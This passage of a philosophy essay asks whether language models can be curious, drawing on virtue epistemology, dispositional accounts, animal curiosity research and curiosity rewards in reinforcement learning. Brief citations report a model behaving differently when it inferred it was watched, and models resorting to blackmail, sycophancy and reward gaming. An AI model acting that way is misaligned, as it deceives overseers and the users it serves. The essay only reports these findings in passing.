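| Reliably successful | Zagzebski, Driver and Sosa; not Ross, Baehr or Montmarquet; Watson requires success at questioning, not at getting answers | The model's inquiries usually end in true beliefs or better understanding, its own or the user's |

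## The case that language models cannot be curious

Several philosophers think that no AI system meets conditions like these, and at least one thinks that current language models aren't curious at all. If sound, some of their arguments would show that a model lacks the trait of curiosity, while others would show only that its curiosity isn't a virtue.

### Brainard: nothing matters to the model

Lindsay Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, asks whether AI can be creative. She concludes that it can't, partly because creativity requires curiosity and current models have none. Her argument about curiosity runs roughly as follows:

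1. Curiosity, whatever else it is, motivates whoever has it to pursue epistemic goods.
2. A being has that motivation only if it matters to the being whether it gets them.
3. Nothing matters to a current language model, including what it learns.
4. So no current language model is curious.

If the premises are true, language models lack curiosity as a trait, as a passing state and as a virtue. But Brainard limits her claim to the models available to the public in the summer of 2023, and she doesn't base it on their being artificial. She accepts that brains and computers obey the same physical laws, so she allows that a later machine could be curious.

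Brainard illustrates the motivation with two carpenters who each build a dollhouse. One has a commission and follows a plan from a library book. The other starts with a vague idea and works partly to see what she can make, so she cares what she finds out along the way. ChatGPT, by contrast, wrote Brainard a sonnet about cheese when she asked, but it couldn't have decided to write one. The sonnet is full of praise for cheese, yet nobody would conclude from it that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. We should be equally careful about inferring curiosity from text that expresses fascination.

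Brainard also gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, and it replied that it had no preferences. This is poor evidence that it lacks curiosity, since developers can train a model to claim or deny a love of learning, whether or not it has one.

Brainard bases her argument that models lack the agency needed for creativity on two further claims. The first is that they have no inner dialogue. Researchers at Microsoft had reported that GPT-4 had nothing like a scratchpad for working out steps before it answered, and didn't review its answers unless a user asked. The second, which she takes from Elena Popa, is that AI models can pursue goals but can't set their own.

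The claim that language models lack an inner dialogue is largely out of date, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering and can catch mistakes as they do. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model behaved differently depending on whether it inferred that someone was observing it, and reasoned about this in its scratchpad. We can argue about what that reasoning amounted to, but the scratchpad plainly gave the model a place to reason.

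Newer systems have weakened the claim about goals less. Some assistants now work for long periods as agents, keeping track of a project and choosing their own next steps. If the hospital administrator asked such an agent why admissions fell in March, it might decide to check the staff rota and then the ambulance records. It would set those two goals itself, but in order to achieve the goal it was given, and Brainard already allowed for goals of this kind.

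In any case, neither claim seems necessary for curiosity. Brainard accepts that other animals are curious, and she quotes Jonathan Kvanvig's description of curiosity as looking "for no particular reason to see what is around the corner". A cat that explores a cupboard has no scratchpad, and it didn't choose its interest in cupboards as Brainard might choose to work towards a purple belt in jiu-jitsu. The two claims may well be relevant to creativity, but they can't rule out curiosity in a model without also ruling it out in the cat.

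She also says that a model won't pursue anything unless someone has told it to. The question about the missing Tuesdays seems to be a small counterexample, because the administrator asked only for totals. The model would have produced nothing without her request, but people can also become curious while doing a task they were given, like the employee sent to count the paper.

That leaves premise 3, which depends on what "matter" means. If things matter only to a being that feels something about them, Brainard needs to show that models have no feelings. In a weaker sense, an answer matters to a system if the system keeps looking when the first source doesn't help, notices when a reply misses the point, and gives up something else to get the answer. Finding out whether current models do these things requires experiments, and a look at ChatGPT in 2023 isn't enough.

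Brainard borrows one possible test from Watson, who says that it is generally wrong to call someone curious about a subject if he turns down free information about it. Watson's example is a student who tells his professor that he is curious about something in the lecture but won't stay a few minutes to hear more, although he has nowhere else to be. The test works less well on a model, because one trained to be agreeable would probably accept any offer of information, whether or not it was curious. It would be more informative to see what the model did when it had to give something up to get the information.

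### The argument from borrowed goals

Brainard considers the objection that models do have preferences, which they inherit from the people who wrote their training text, trained them and prompt them. She replies that these preferences don't matter to the model. Others think that the inheritance is itself the problem:

1. A curious agent's wish to know must be its own.
2. A language model gets all its goals from its developers, its trainers and its users.
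3. So any wish to know behind its questions belongs to them.

Allison Parrish, a programmer and poet whom Brainard quotes, says it will always be a mistake to attribute volition to a computer rather than to its programmers. She publishes her computer-generated poems under her own name alone, just as nobody credits a Jackson Pollock painting to Pollock and a paint can. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) makes a related distinction, drawn from the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, between natural things, which have ends of their own, and AI systems, which have goal-directed programs that engineers imposed on them. He calls the AI systems' kind of goal-directedness "teleonomy", a term that the biologist Ernst Mayr used for behaviour directed by a program.

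Mayr's idea is hard to use against curiosity in language models, because he applied it to living things. As Tabaczek records in a footnote, Mayr thought that an individual's behaviour, so far as it depends on a genetic code, is exactly as purposive as that of a programmed computer. If having a program rules out curiosity, then cats aren't curious either. People also get many of their interests from parents and teachers. Zare, who doubts that current models have any character, still allows that an agent's values may come from outside, provided they become stable constraints on how it represents reasons and consequences.

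Parrish's comparison fits some cases. If the system prompt told the model to flag anomalies, it seems fair to say that the software supplier wanted to know about the Tuesdays. Without such an instruction, it is harder to find a person who wanted to know. The developers never saw the table, and the administrator hadn't noticed the gap. If the argument worked, it would rule out the trait as well as the virtue, but it seems to work only when the behaviour depends on somebody's instruction.

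### Constantinescu and Crisp: behaving virtuously without being virtuous

In 2022 Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp asked whether AI systems can be virtuous. They answered, as Tabaczek reports, that such systems can behave in a virtuous way but cannot genuinely be virtuous. Their main concern is with social robots, such as companions for isolated people, and they rely on Aristotle's account of virtue:

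1. A virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, judges well what the circumstances require, and acts from a firm character.
2. She acts for the right reasons only if she consciously perceives her situation and those reasons have become part of how she lives.
3. She learns to judge circumstances through her own history of choosing and acting, guided by some idea of how to live.
4. An AI system calculates its responses from training data, and has no such experience, history or idea.
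5. So an AI system can do what a virtuous person would do, but it isn't virtuous.

They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A person could push the child clear, a rolling stone could do so by accident, and so could a robot trained to protect children. They allow that the robot may be more like the person than the stone, since it has to work out what protecting this child requires, but they deny that it acts virtuously.

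Constantinescu and Crisp wrote about moral virtues, but their argument also applies to intellectual virtues if we understand these as similar to moral ones, as responsibilists do. A language model could then ask exactly what a curious person would ask without having the virtue of curiosity. This does not rule out its having curiosity as a trait. Indeed, their distinction between behaving virtuously and being virtuous would be hard to draw if AI systems had no regular behavioural tendencies.

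One weakness of their argument against the virtue is that it depends heavily on whether AI systems have experiences. They think that an AI system's lack of feelings already disqualifies it, but they set this aside because their opponents would call the requirement too demanding and too human-centred. Premise 2 then brings conscious experience back in. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a later restatement of their position, states explicitly that artificial agents lack the "phenomenological building block" for acting for the right reasons.

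Constantinescu and Crisp also concede that AI may soon act with knowledge and choose actions for their own sake, but they say that artificial agents lack moral motivation. It's hard to see how both can be true. If a model could choose to pursue a question for its own sake, it would have a large part of what Ross means by the right motive. Saying that the model only calculates doesn't help much, because this is another form of the redescription fallacy.

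The point about history is stronger. Aristotle's virtuous person learns what a situation calls for by making mistakes over a lifetime, and a model in a single conversation has little comparable history.

Another reply, which Ohlhorst makes in *Virtues for AI* (2025), is that the traditional virtues suit human agents, and that we need new "artificial virtues" for systems with such different structures and capacities. This may help someone designing a model. But if "inquisitive" means something new when we apply it to AI, a model may be inquisitive in that sense and still fall short of Watson's standard.

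Tabaczek takes a middle position. On a thin definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, and he thinks that an AI system might have one even if engineers set its goals. He even includes curiosity in a list of modern intellectual virtues, at least some of which he thinks AI might have. He denies that AI can have the full human virtues that Aquinas describes, one of which, wisdom, is ultimately concerned with God as the first cause of everything. (Plenty of curious people would fail that one too.)

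### Zare: emotion without character

Zare grants more to current models than Brainard does. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), whose work Zare discusses, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering them changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, told users what they wanted to hear, or gamed its tasks for reward. Zare concludes that models have a limited but genuine "functional" organisation of emotion, meaning that some of their internal states affect behaviour partly as emotions do. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question. Zare nonetheless denies that the model has character:

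1. Character is a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions, which may be virtuous, vicious or neutral.
2. Such dispositions belong to an agent only if it has something at stake, a continuing history, and a model of itself that connects that history to lasting values.
3. Current language models don't meet these three conditions.
4. So they have no character.

To have something at stake, in this sense, a system must depend on conditions that it can't disregard. A model can ignore the words "battery low" in its text, or contradict them a line later, but a robot with a flat battery stops. Zare uses gratitude to explain the need for a history. A model can write a grateful reply, but it doesn't usually carry forward any sense of obligation to the person who helped it. Shame also requires a self with a past to be ashamed of and a standing that it could lose.

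Curiosity seems to demand less than either. Someone can wonder about the missing Tuesdays without thinking about herself or remembering anything from before she saw the table. Zare allows that a robot with real stakes but no history could have emotional states tied to the present situation, and those could presumably include curiosity. Zare also admits to having argued for the three conditions without showing that they are necessary.

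Some current systems may come close to having stakes. Zare suggests giving an agent a limit on tool calls or computing time that the software really enforces, and checking whether running low changes its plans in a way that a mere description of running low does not. We could adapt this to curiosity. If an agent with few searches left spent one on the hospital's Tuesdays, although its task didn't require it, the answer would at least have cost it something. (It might also be a worse assistant.)

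Character in Zare's sense includes vices and neutral dispositions as well as virtues, so the argument would also rule out curiosity as a trait, if that trait has to be a disposition to have certain emotions. It wouldn't rule out a trait in the more neutral sense, because Zare accepts that training substantially changes a model's representations and behavioural dispositions.

### The argument from feeling

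Brainard, Constantinescu and Crisp all seem to rely at some point on the thought that models feel nothing. Ross's definitions of the state and the trait make it possible to turn this into an argument of its own:

1. To be curious about something is to feel a pull towards finding out about it.
2. The trait of curiosity is a disposition to have that feeling.
3. Language models have no feelings.
4. So a language model can have neither the state nor the trait.

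It would follow that a model can't have the virtue either. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, gives some reasons to take the argument seriously. He asks whether a robot would feel any pleasure in satisfying its curiosity, and points out that human needs and emotions are deeply rooted in our bodies and evolutionary history. He also borrows the roboticist Rodney Brooks's phrase "suitcase words" for words like "learning" that carry extra implications. When we say that a person is learning, we usually imply that she is conscious and has some idea of what she is doing. Computer scientists say that a machine is learning without implying either. "Curious" could easily come to be used of machines in the same way.

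Dorobantu also wonders how curiosity would work in a creature with direct access to databases of knowledge. This worries me less, because a historian who lives next to a good library can still be curious, and a database may not record why one hospital's table has no entries for Tuesdays.

Premise 3 may well be true, but nobody has established it. Dorobantu notes that we have no good theory of why anything is conscious, and he is inclined to put the burden of proof on those who say that AI could never be conscious. His argument is about what is possible in the long run, so it gives us no reason to think that today's models have feelings. If Ross's definition is right, we don't know whether a model can be curious.

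We can also question premise 1. Suppose a man spends thirty years tracing the origins of place names. He writes to archives, leaves his dinner to read their replies, and keeps returning to doubtful etymologies, but when asked he reports no particular feeling about the work. Most people would still call him curious. Brainard observes that even philosophers who don't think curiosity is a desire agree that it motivates, and something can motivate people without their noticing a feeling. Tabaczek suggests that intellectual virtues may not need emotions, although moral virtues do. On this looser view, a lack of feeling would count only against having the virtue of curiosity, and only if that virtue includes pleasure, as philosophers such as Baehr think.

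### The argument from cultivation

The orthodox view that people acquire virtues by their own effort and choices suggests another objection:

1. An excellence is a virtue only if the agent's own efforts and choices helped to form it.
2. A language model's dispositions come from training that other people design and carry out.
3. So none of its dispositions is a virtue.

*Care ethics and the transformation of care* states flatly that AI systems lack the capacity for character development and cannot cultivate virtue. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* describes more fully what they would lack. In its account, people acquire virtue in stages, becoming more sensitive to what virtuous action involves and gaining more control over it, including over their own perception, imagination and foresight.

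A model's training does have something in common with the early stages of acquiring a virtue. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model produces responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. This is a little like forming a habit by repeated action, which is how Tabaczek says virtues arise. Small children don't choose their training either. Their parents answer some questions and ignore others, and the children learn what sort of question is worth asking.

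But a person can later notice that she has stopped taking an interest in anything outside her job, and try to change that. A deployed model might write that it intends to ask better questions, but its weights would stay the same. So the objection has some force, even if we count a well-brought-up child's curiosity as the beginning of a virtue.

Zare asks what the training rewarded, which I think is a more useful question. Training for approval can produce good habits, but it can also reward shortcuts. If human raters preferred answers that sounded interested, the model may have learned to sound interested, as people can too.

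One could also argue that curiosity comes too easily to a model. Dorobantu makes this point about patience, saying that something is lost when an AI has no inner resistance to overcome. A student who asks a question in front of two hundred people has to overcome embarrassment, and a model presumably doesn't. But Zare explains that, for Aristotle, a person who acts well against her inclinations is only self-controlled, while a virtuous person's feelings agree with her actions. So on Aristotle's view, the ease with which a model asks questions doesn't count against it.

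None of this applies to curiosity as a trait. Some people seem to have always been inquisitive, and we call them curious without asking whether they worked at it.

### The argument from fixed weights

Because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, one might think that its questions are pointless from its own point of view:

1. To be curious is to want to improve one's own knowledge or understanding.
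2. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing that it learns.
3. So asking a question cannot improve its knowledge or understanding.
4. So its questions cannot come from curiosity.

Premise 2 is true of the weights, but a model in use also has the conversation to draw on. Suppose the administrator explains that the ward closes on Tuesdays in March. For the rest of the conversation, the model can calculate admissions per open day and stop asking about those rows. If the April table also has no Tuesdays, it can ask whether the closure went on longer than planned, which it couldn't have asked before she answered. This gain may last only an hour, but people also learn things they soon forget, such as the platform for this evening's train.

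The last step doesn't follow in any case. Someone whose illness prevents her from forming lasting memories can still want to know who is at the door. Her curiosity depends on what she wants now, even if she'll forget the answer by tomorrow. And on Watson's account, an inquisitive person can aim to improve someone else's understanding, so the model could be asking for the administrator's benefit.

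Some products add a memory, so a note about the Tuesday closures could reappear in a conversation in May. Zare doubts that this amounts to a memory of one's own past. A log gives the model more text, whereas an integrated memory would change how it evaluates things and what it expects. Zare proposes checking whether an agent still responds differently when nobody inserts the relevant note. A model that relied only on the note would fail this test and ask about the Tuesdays again. Zare also cites Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher (2025), who think a continuing self depends on something more basic than stored episodes, so adding a memory isn't enough to give a system one.

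Having no memory of one's own past may be a serious problem for gratitude or shame, but it doesn't prevent knowing a ward's opening hours. A receptionist who reads the hours off a card on her desk knows them well enough to tell callers and to notice when a new table conflicts with them.

The argument is stronger as a claim about how curiosity develops. As the history student learns more about Weimar, she notices puzzles she would once have missed, and over some years she gets better at judging which are worth her time. Notes can give a model more facts to reason from, and perhaps some advice on what to look for, but they don't retrain its judgement. A model that relies on notes might therefore be unable to develop the virtue as a person does, but it could still be curious about the Tuesdays.

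## The case that a trait is a pattern of behaviour and its causes

Most arguments against curiosity in language models depend on what a model is made of, what it feels or where its goals came from. We rarely mention these things when we describe people's characters. When we call a colleague extraverted, we usually mean that he enjoys meeting people, talks a lot and takes the lead in a group, and we would take the word back if he did none of these things. Some philosophers think that having a trait always consists of having dispositions like these. On their view, a language model would be curious if it had the right dispositions and the right sort of process produced them, even though it is made of weights rather than neurons.

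### Dennett on predicting a system

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer meant it to do, as most of us do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a program to save its queen. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across a wide range of cases, the system really has beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides is needed.

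The hospital administrator's model asked why her table had no admissions on Tuesdays. From the design stance, we might say that post-training left it with a habit of flagging empty cells. From the intentional stance, we might say that it wants to know what happened on Tuesdays. Both descriptions predict the question she saw, but they predict different behaviour afterwards. A model that wants to know should look at the hospital calendar if it has access to one, drop the subject once she explains, and raise it again if a later table conflicts with her explanation. A model with only the habit would keep flagging empty cells in the same way after she explains.

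Millière and Buckner describe a stronger argument of this kind, which Cappelen and Dever made in 2025. We are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and we say, and mean literally, that language models answer ours. Answering makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that we are justified in ascribing those to models. The argument would be hard to extend to curiosity, because people also ask questions to be polite, to test a pupil or to fill in a form. We can therefore recognise that a model has asked something without supposing that it wants to know.

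### Schwitzgebel on matching a stereotype

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) gives a fuller account of what the dispositions would have to be. The paper is mainly about attitudes such as believing, valuing and loving, but it models them on personality traits. Schwitzgebel thinks that to be extraverted is just to match the stereotype of an extravert well enough. A stereotype here is a cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic, some central and others peripheral. The stereotype of a curious person presumably includes noticing oddities, following them up, remembering the answers and enjoying all of this.

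Schwitzgebel allows circumstances to excuse a failure to show a disposition. Someone who tends to interpret her colleagues charitably still has that tendency when she is asleep or in a foul mood. Similarly, a curious model could be excused for asking no questions if its system prompt forbids them.

Schwitzgebel uses an imaginary case to argue that it doesn't matter what underlies the dispositions. Aliens gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They plan ways to get more molybdenum, praise each other's trades and feel pleasure when a trade succeeds. We would say that they value molybdenum over gold, although we know nothing about their biology, and Schwitzgebel thinks we would be right even if they turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood. He also imagines the reverse case, in which a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head.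 Andi guesses three feet when asked, and is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. She doesn't believe the sentence, even though it is stored in her head.

This helps the case for curious models less than it seems to, because the aliens have feelings. Schwitzgebel says Dennett and other earlier philosophers gave too much weight to outward behaviour, and he considers inner experience equally important. A model that did everything a curious person does but felt nothing would therefore match only part of the stereotype.

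Schwitzgebel also describes partial matches. In his example, Alfred, a manager who owes his career to an older colleague, feels grateful in some moods and resentful in others. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and that once we have described when he feels which, there is nothing left to find out. We might say the same about the curiosity of a model that inquires like a curious person but has no feelings. Alternatively, we could disregard feelings when we call a model curious, as we disregard speech when we say what a dog believes. Schwitzgebel thinks this is harmless with dogs because nobody supposes that they can talk. With language models it could mislead, since many users aren't sure whether a chatbot feels anything.

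Schwitzgebel also notices that stereotypes overlap, so someone who matches one may nearly match another. This may explain why the question about the Tuesdays is so hard to interpret. A careful bookkeeper and a curious one would both ask it, because querying missing rows belongs to both stereotypes. But only the curious one would ask about an oddity that didn't affect the totals, such as a ward named after a racehorse.

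### Why the causes matter

A purely behavioural account has a well-known problem. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that stores every possible conversation and looks up each reply to what someone has just typed. Blockhead could produce every question that a curious person would ask, yet hardly anyone would call it curious.

A functional account excludes Blockhead by including causes. It defines a trait by what triggers it, what it leads to and how it interacts with the system's other states. Something unexplained would trigger curiosity, which would lead the system to attend to it and search for an explanation. Finding an answer should reduce the search, a more urgent task should be able to interrupt it, and what the system already knows should affect what triggers its curiosity. Blockhead has no such interacting states, because it takes each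 reply straight from a list.

Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner point out that models can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A subtler sceptic would say that models fill in between memorised examples, and so do well only on cases close to what they have seen. The administrator's model may have been trained on thousands of exchanges in which an analyst queries missing dates. It would be stronger evidence of curiosity if the model also noticed an unfamiliar kind of gap in a type of record that people seldom discuss online.

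Researchers can also examine the causes directly. Millière and Buckner explain the method with an example from grammar. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks if a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She trains a small program, called a probe, to read this from the model's internal activity, then alters that activity and checks whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. If it does, the model used the information as well as containing it.

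A researcher could try the same thing with the hospital's table. A probe might detect a state that represents the missing Tuesdays, and the researcher could then erase that state. If the model no longer asked its question, the gap had been causing it. If the model still asked about some other row, a general habit of querying tables would be the better explanation. These results would need checking, because a probe can detect something other than what it was trained to find. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Even a successful experiment wouldn't show whether the model was curious or just careful.

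### Van Eyghen on virtues defined by function

Van Eyghen (2025) applies the same approach to virtues in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*. He asks how AI compares with people if we understand intellectual virtues functionally, as behaving similarly to virtuous people. He argues that AI is likely to exceed humans in unbiased perception and in thinking without stereotypes, which would make it more accurate in visual tasks and fairer. He expects humans to keep an advantage in other virtues, including creativity and intellectual autonomy.

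Curiosity seems to share something with both groups. A reader is more likely to notice that a table has no Tuesdays if they see what is there rather than what they expect, and software doesn't get bored partway through a long table. But a curious person also decides for herself what is worth looking into, which is close to intellectual autonomy. So if Van Eyghen is right, we might expect models to be better than people at spotting things to be curious about, and worse at choosing among them when nobody has set a task.

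His definition requires only similar behaviour, so Watson's pupil who is paid a pound for each good question would meet it, at least while the payments continued. Like Sosa's reliabilism, it leaves out the motive that Watson and Ross care about most.

*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, an abstract from ChatGPT's early days, ties the virtues more closely to what goes on inside a thinker. It treats traits such as curiosity as strengths of slow, controlled thought, which includes investigating well and monitoring one's other thinking. It likens statistical models to fast, automatic thought and treats programs that follow explicit rules as closer to the slow kind. Models that write out their reasoning and correct it have since blurred that distinction.

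### Carruthers on curiosity without a concept of knowledge

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that a creature can be curious with no conception of its own mind or anyone else's. He observes that nearly all researchers who study curiosity in the brain define it as a desire to know or learn something. This definition seems to require that a curious creature have some idea of knowledge. That requirement would leave two unattractive options: either cats and rats aren't curious, or they can think about their own minds, for which we have little evidence.

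A later paper, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, collects the evidence from animals. Young rats in a new maze run up and down its corridors, sniffing in the corners, and build a mental map as they go. Monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn whether a reward is coming, even though they can't affect whether it comes. In primates, the same brain mechanisms make both new information and other rewards attractive. Yet scientists still dispute whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such.

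A drive can have a purpose that the animal doesn't think about. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into the body, and eating them satisfies it, but a hungry dog can want the food in front of it without having the idea of a nutrient. Likewise, the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge, and learning satisfies it, but a curious rat may simply want to look round the next corner.

Carruthers first suggested, in work from 2018 and 2021, that a curious animal is in a state rather like a desire, with a question as its content. For example, a chimpanzee might hear one male threaten another. If one of them always wins, she predicts the result at once and loses interest. If they are evenly matched, she can't predict it, and this puts her in a state with the content *who will win*, which makes her look up and watch. Her ignorance causes the state, but she doesn't have to think "I don't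 know who will win".

The motoric theory also drops the question. In this theory, the brain produces a signal of ignorance that directly activates urges to attend, approach, sniff or handle. These actions come to seem attractive, and what the animal learns from them is rewarding. This explains why curiosity can fade gradually as a rat gets to know a maze, whereas a simple question has either been answered or not. It also explains how an animal can weigh curiosity against other things, such as fear. Someone who meets a bear may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it.

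Children could learn to ask questions in much the same way. A parent reading aloud says, "What will little bear do? Let's turn the page and find out." The next page satisfies the child's curiosity, and she learns that asking tends to bring answers. On this account, asking is a way to satisfy curiosity, as sniffing is.

In *Curious to Know*, Haziza defends the traditional view that curiosity is a desire to know, and replies that the argument from animals rests on questionable assumptions about desires and about how we ascribe attitudes. For instance, we often say that a dog wants its owner to come home without wondering whether it has the concept of ownership.

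If Carruthers is right, a curious agent doesn't need a concept of knowledge, an ability to reflect on its own ignorance or a belief that knowledge is valuable. Ross may still be right that the virtue of curiosity requires an appreciation of epistemic goods for their own sake, but he was willing to call a fieldmouse curious without it.

However, these requirements were never the hardest for language models to meet, since a model can discuss knowledge and ignorance at length and can readily say "I don't know". The doubt is whether a model has any urge to explore, which a rat has even though it lacks the concepts. Carruthers's remaining requirements are a signal of ignorance, a push towards investigating, some reward in learning, and trade-offs with other aims. The motoric theory also treats curiosity as an affective state, in a broad sense that covers desires and moods as well as emotions,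 so it doesn't refute the argument from feeling. It does suggest looking for something that moves the model to act, and worrying less about whether the model can describe it.

### Curiosity as a reward

Computer scientists have tried to build a push to explore directly into agents, using reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are very rare, because an agent acting at random may never find one. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave their agents an extra reward whenever something happened that the agents had not predicted.

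Their agent sees the current state of a game, chooses an action and predicts the next state. It makes the prediction in terms of a list of numerical features, which summarise the picture on the screen. The curiosity reward depends on how wrong the prediction was:

$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the features of the next state, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ for the agent's prediction of them, and $\eta$ for a number that scales the reward. Suppose there are only two features and $\eta$ is 1. The agent opens a door for the first time, predicts (3, 1) and gets (1, 2). The errors are 2 and −1, their squares add up to 5, and the reward is 2.5. After opening the door many times, it predicts (1.2, 1.9). The squares now add up to 0.05 and the reward is only 0.025, so the agent does better to open some other door.

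Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with only this reward, and it got through a significant part of the level. In the 3-D game *Doom*, a curious agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and this carried over to a new map with different textures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues later trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, many of them Atari games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agents performed surprisingly well, as seeking surprises was often a good way to score points.

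This reward causes trouble when the agent meets something that nobody can learn to predict. Suppose a television shows white noise, and one feature of it jumps at random between 1 and −1. The agent's best prediction is 0, so the squared error is always 1 and the reward is always 0.5, twenty times what the familiar door now gives. An agent that maximises reward will stay in front of the television indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues make the same point with leaves moving in a breeze, which would hold the attention of an agent that tried to predict every pixel.

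Their remedy was to choose the features carefully. They trained a second network to infer, from two successive states, which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help identify the action, and the network's features tend to leave them out. But the remedy fails when the noise depends on the agent's actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave such an agent a remote control that changed the TV channel, and the agent was trapped again.

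Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another approach in 1991, which is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. The agent then gets no reward for watching television noise, because its predictions of the noise never improve. Pathak and colleagues knew of the idea, but in 2017 they thought there was no practical way to compute this improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) presents a practical method and tests it in a small grid world where one half emits learnable patterns and the other half emits noise. The agent starts on the edge of the noisy half, so it has to leave to learn anything.

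On a simple functional definition, we should probably call the agent in front of the television curious, because the way it learns gives it a standing disposition to seek out what it can't predict. Its curiosity would still be a long way from a virtue, because the agent lacks the discernment that Ross asks for.

The improved agent with carefully chosen features has a different limitation. Pathak and colleagues say an agent has no incentive to know about things that make no difference to it, so they designed the features to leave those things out. This suits an agent that has to find its way out of a maze, but people are curious about many things that make no difference to them, including distant stars and the causes of hyperinflation in the Weimar Republic.

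### A curiosity bonus for language models

Engineers have begun to use similar rewards on language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, were training a model to solve mathematical problems. A program checked each final answer against the correct one, and the model received a reward if they matched. Models trained in this way tend to settle too early on a few familiar methods. To encourage variety, Dai and colleagues added a bonus for responses that the model itself found improbable:

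$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

In this formula, $q$ is the problem, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$ is the probability the model assigned to each token. $B$ is about 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5.

A model that received this bonus without limit could earn it by writing improbable nonsense. Dai and colleagues therefore capped it at a fraction of the original reward $r$:

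$$\tilde{r} = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the cap, $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that engineers can reduce as training goes on. The totals below use invented settings: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, $\omega_t$ and $\alpha$ are 1, and $\kappa$ is 2.

| | Familiar response (0.9 per token) | Unusual response (0.5 per token) |
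|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong answer | −0.89 | −0.50 |

The bonus rewards the model most for a correct answer reached in an unusual way and penalises it most for a confident mistake. Dai and colleagues found that with the bonus, the model remained more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, whereas without it, the model's confidence gradually stopped indicating whether it was right.

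They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, and its average score on four sets of mathematical problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. When they kept the bonus at full strength throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2. They got the best result by keeping the bonus strong early on and then removing it abruptly, so that the model earned rewards only for correct answers in the last part of training.

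Dai and colleagues say that their method uses the model's "own intrinsic sense of curiosity". That is a natural term in their field, but it doesn't show that the finished model is curious. The bonus is part of the training procedure, and the model no longer receives it once it is in use. The bonus also rewards improbable solutions, which is rather different from rewarding a desire to find out. An improbable solution needn't tell the model anything about the world, and during this training the model had nobody to ask and nothing to look up. Finally, the test scores measure correct answers, so a model could reach 50.6 by trying more methods during training, then finish with a better method and no inclination to explore.

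A curiosity bonus may still affect behaviour after training ends. Evolution presumably favoured rats that explored, and a rat explores a maze today because that history shaped its brain, even though natural selection isn't acting on it there. The *Doom* agent's way of walking also carried over to a map it had never seen. Training with a curiosity bonus might likewise give a language model a lasting tendency to inquire. Training without one might too, since the model has read a great deal of text by curious people. Either way, we would have to look for the tendency in the deployed model, for example by giving it tables with and without oddities.

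### Are web crawlers curious?

One objection to defining curiosity as a pattern of behaviour with suitable causes is that a web crawler would then be about the most curious thing there is. A web crawler is a program that collects pages for a search engine. It opens a page, saves the text and follows the links to pages it hasn't seen, and it keeps doing this all day without prompting. According to the objection, the account must be wrong because it leads to this absurd result.

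The usual reply is that a crawler's behaviour isn't broad, flexible or integrated enough to count as curiosity. Breadth here has to mean a range of ways to respond, because a crawler covers more topics than any scholar. A crawler only downloads pages and follows links, while a curious person looks more closely, asks around, tries things out, compares accounts and sometimes gives up.

Flexibility separates them more clearly. If a crawler found the hospital's admissions table online, it would save it and move on, whether or not the table included Tuesdays. Nothing on the page would prompt it to look for the ward's opening hours, and if a link there was broken, it wouldn't look elsewhere for the same information. The motoric theory includes a similar contrast between wandering about picking up whatever is new, which a crawler does a lot, and searching for something in particular.

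Integration is how the search affects everything else a system does. When the history student finds out why the Weimar Republic printed so much money, she reads the next chapter differently. A curious person may also decide she has no time to look into something today. The pages a basic crawler fetches affect what it does next only by adding links to its list.

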